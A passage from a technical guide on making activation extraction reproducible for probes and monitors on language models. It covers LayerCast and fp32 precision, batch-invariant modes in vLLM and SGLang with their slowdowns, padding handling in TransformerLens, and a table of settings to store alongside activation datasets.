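| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 1.76 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
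| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

LayerCast was about as stable as fp32 on most of the benchmarks, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. The benchmarks measured generated answers, but activations should also be more stable because every computation runs in fp32. With weights stored this way, Khatri could probably have used the same GPU for every run.

fp32 and LayerCast do change what the researcher studies. If a model runs in bf16 in practice, a monitor will read bf16 activations, and a probe trained on fp32 ones should be tested on them too.

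Batch-invariant kernels keep the faster format but add numbers in a fixed order that is often not the fastest. The Thinking Machines test generated 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. LMSYS timed the serving program SGLang on 256 requests to the same model on an H200, with 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 input tokens and the same number of output tokens.

| Software and attention kernel | Extra time in batch-invariant mode |
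|---|---|
| vLLM, first version | 112% (26 to 55 seconds) |
| vLLM, improved attention kernel | 62% (26 to 42 seconds) |
| SGLang, FlashInfer | 24% to 46% |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 27% to 36% |
| SGLang, Triton | 45% to 55% |

SGLang's deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34.35% with FlashInfer and FlashAttention-3. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. All these timings date from 2025 and mostly reflect generation, so they may overstate the slowdown when extracting activations from finished texts. For matrix products alone, Thinking Machines' implementation was about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library, with a larger gap at very small batch sizes.

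Re-encoding the same generated text is the easiest way to compare two configurations, because neither run can choose different tokens. But Khatri points out that a monitor reading activations during generation is still affected when the runs diverge. Khatri's options for such a monitor are to use batch-invariant decoding, re-encode the text before the probe reads it, or measure how often the verdicts flip.

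### Current software support

According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, batch invariance is still in beta, and a researcher turns it on by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. It works on AMD Instinct GPUs, Intel GPUs that support Triton, and Nvidia GPUs with compute capability (Nvidia's number for a GPU generation) 8.0 or higher. The A100 has 8.0. Documentation for an earlier version of vLLM listed a minimum of 9.0, which excluded the A100 and the L4, so support for these GPUs depends on the installed version.

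The tested models include dense and mixture-of-experts models from several families, but Gemma 2 2B is the only Gemma model among them. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM also fixes the order in which it adds their partial results. This doesn't yet work for some unusual vector widths, but none of the tested models has such a width.

Two user reports are good reasons to test the feature before relying on it. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the code that first added the feature to vLLM, and none of the small models they tested was batch invariant on their machines. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model the developers had claimed success with, and the code has changed since.

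*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the other report, by monishver11, concerns one of vLLM's own tests. The test compares ordinary generation, which processes one token per step, with speculative decoding, which checks four tokens at once. The outputs should match in batch-invariant mode, but the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware. The L4 is now within the supported range, so using a supported GPU doesn't guarantee matching outputs.

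In SGLang, the option is "--enable-deterministic-inference". SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six compatible attention back ends, including FlashInfer, FlashAttention-3, FlashAttention-4 and Triton. An older edition of the documentation listed only three, and FlashInfer couldn't reuse cached prefixes in this mode. In 2025, LMSYS reported that results were deterministic on one or two GPUs, but that larger groups of GPUs needed further changes.

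Researchers who need hooks throughout the model often use TransformerLens instead of a serving program. When it builds an attention mask for left-padded text, it also uses the mask to correct positions in models with learned position tables, which handles part of the padding problem. Researchers can also supply a mask directly, and the code checks that it has the same shape as the tokens. According to the documentation, off-by-one position errors usually come from an extra beginning-of-sequence token, for example when a script tokenizes part of a longer prompt separately.

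The library's matrix products can still vary with batch size when the masks are correct. The Thinking Machines kernels replace PyTorch's standard operations without changing the model's code, so they might also work beneath a hook library. Attention needs separate treatment if it runs in a fused kernel. Running the batch-size test above on the captured vectors would show whether the combination works.

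### Settings to store with the activations

Khatri saved logits instead of token ids, so the tokens between the recorded positions are lost. An id takes four bytes, while the fp32 logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens take 400,000, so saving every id adds almost no storage. Khatri also fixed the exact revision of each dataset and assigned the spam messages and TruthfulQA questions to the training and test sets by a hash of their content, which gave every run the same split.

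An activation dataset should include at least the following information.

| Subject | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | name, exact revision, any fine-tuning, quantisation or preprocessing of the weights |
| Text | dataset revision, text identifiers, all token ids, chat template, special tokens |
| Padding | side, padding id, padded length, attention mask, position ids |
| Hook | module name, layer, whether it reads the input or output, token positions |
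| Batch | batch size, order of texts, treatment of the last batch |
| Precision | formats of the weights, computation and stored file, TF32 and autocast settings |
| Attention | the kernel that actually ran, and any limit such as a sliding window |
| Cache | cached or full pass, cache format, prefix reuse, chunked prefill |
| Generation | decoding method, seed, stopping rule, any vectors added during the run |
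| Hardware | GPU model, number of GPUs, how they share the model |
| Software | versions of PyTorch, CUDA, the model library and the attention library, deterministic and batch-invariant settings |

A small stored reference set also helps, for example 20 texts with their activations and the baseline distances for each hook. Before adding new data months later, the researcher can run these texts again and compare the vectors. If the distances exceed the baseline, the new activations shouldn't go into the same dataset until the researcher has found the cause.
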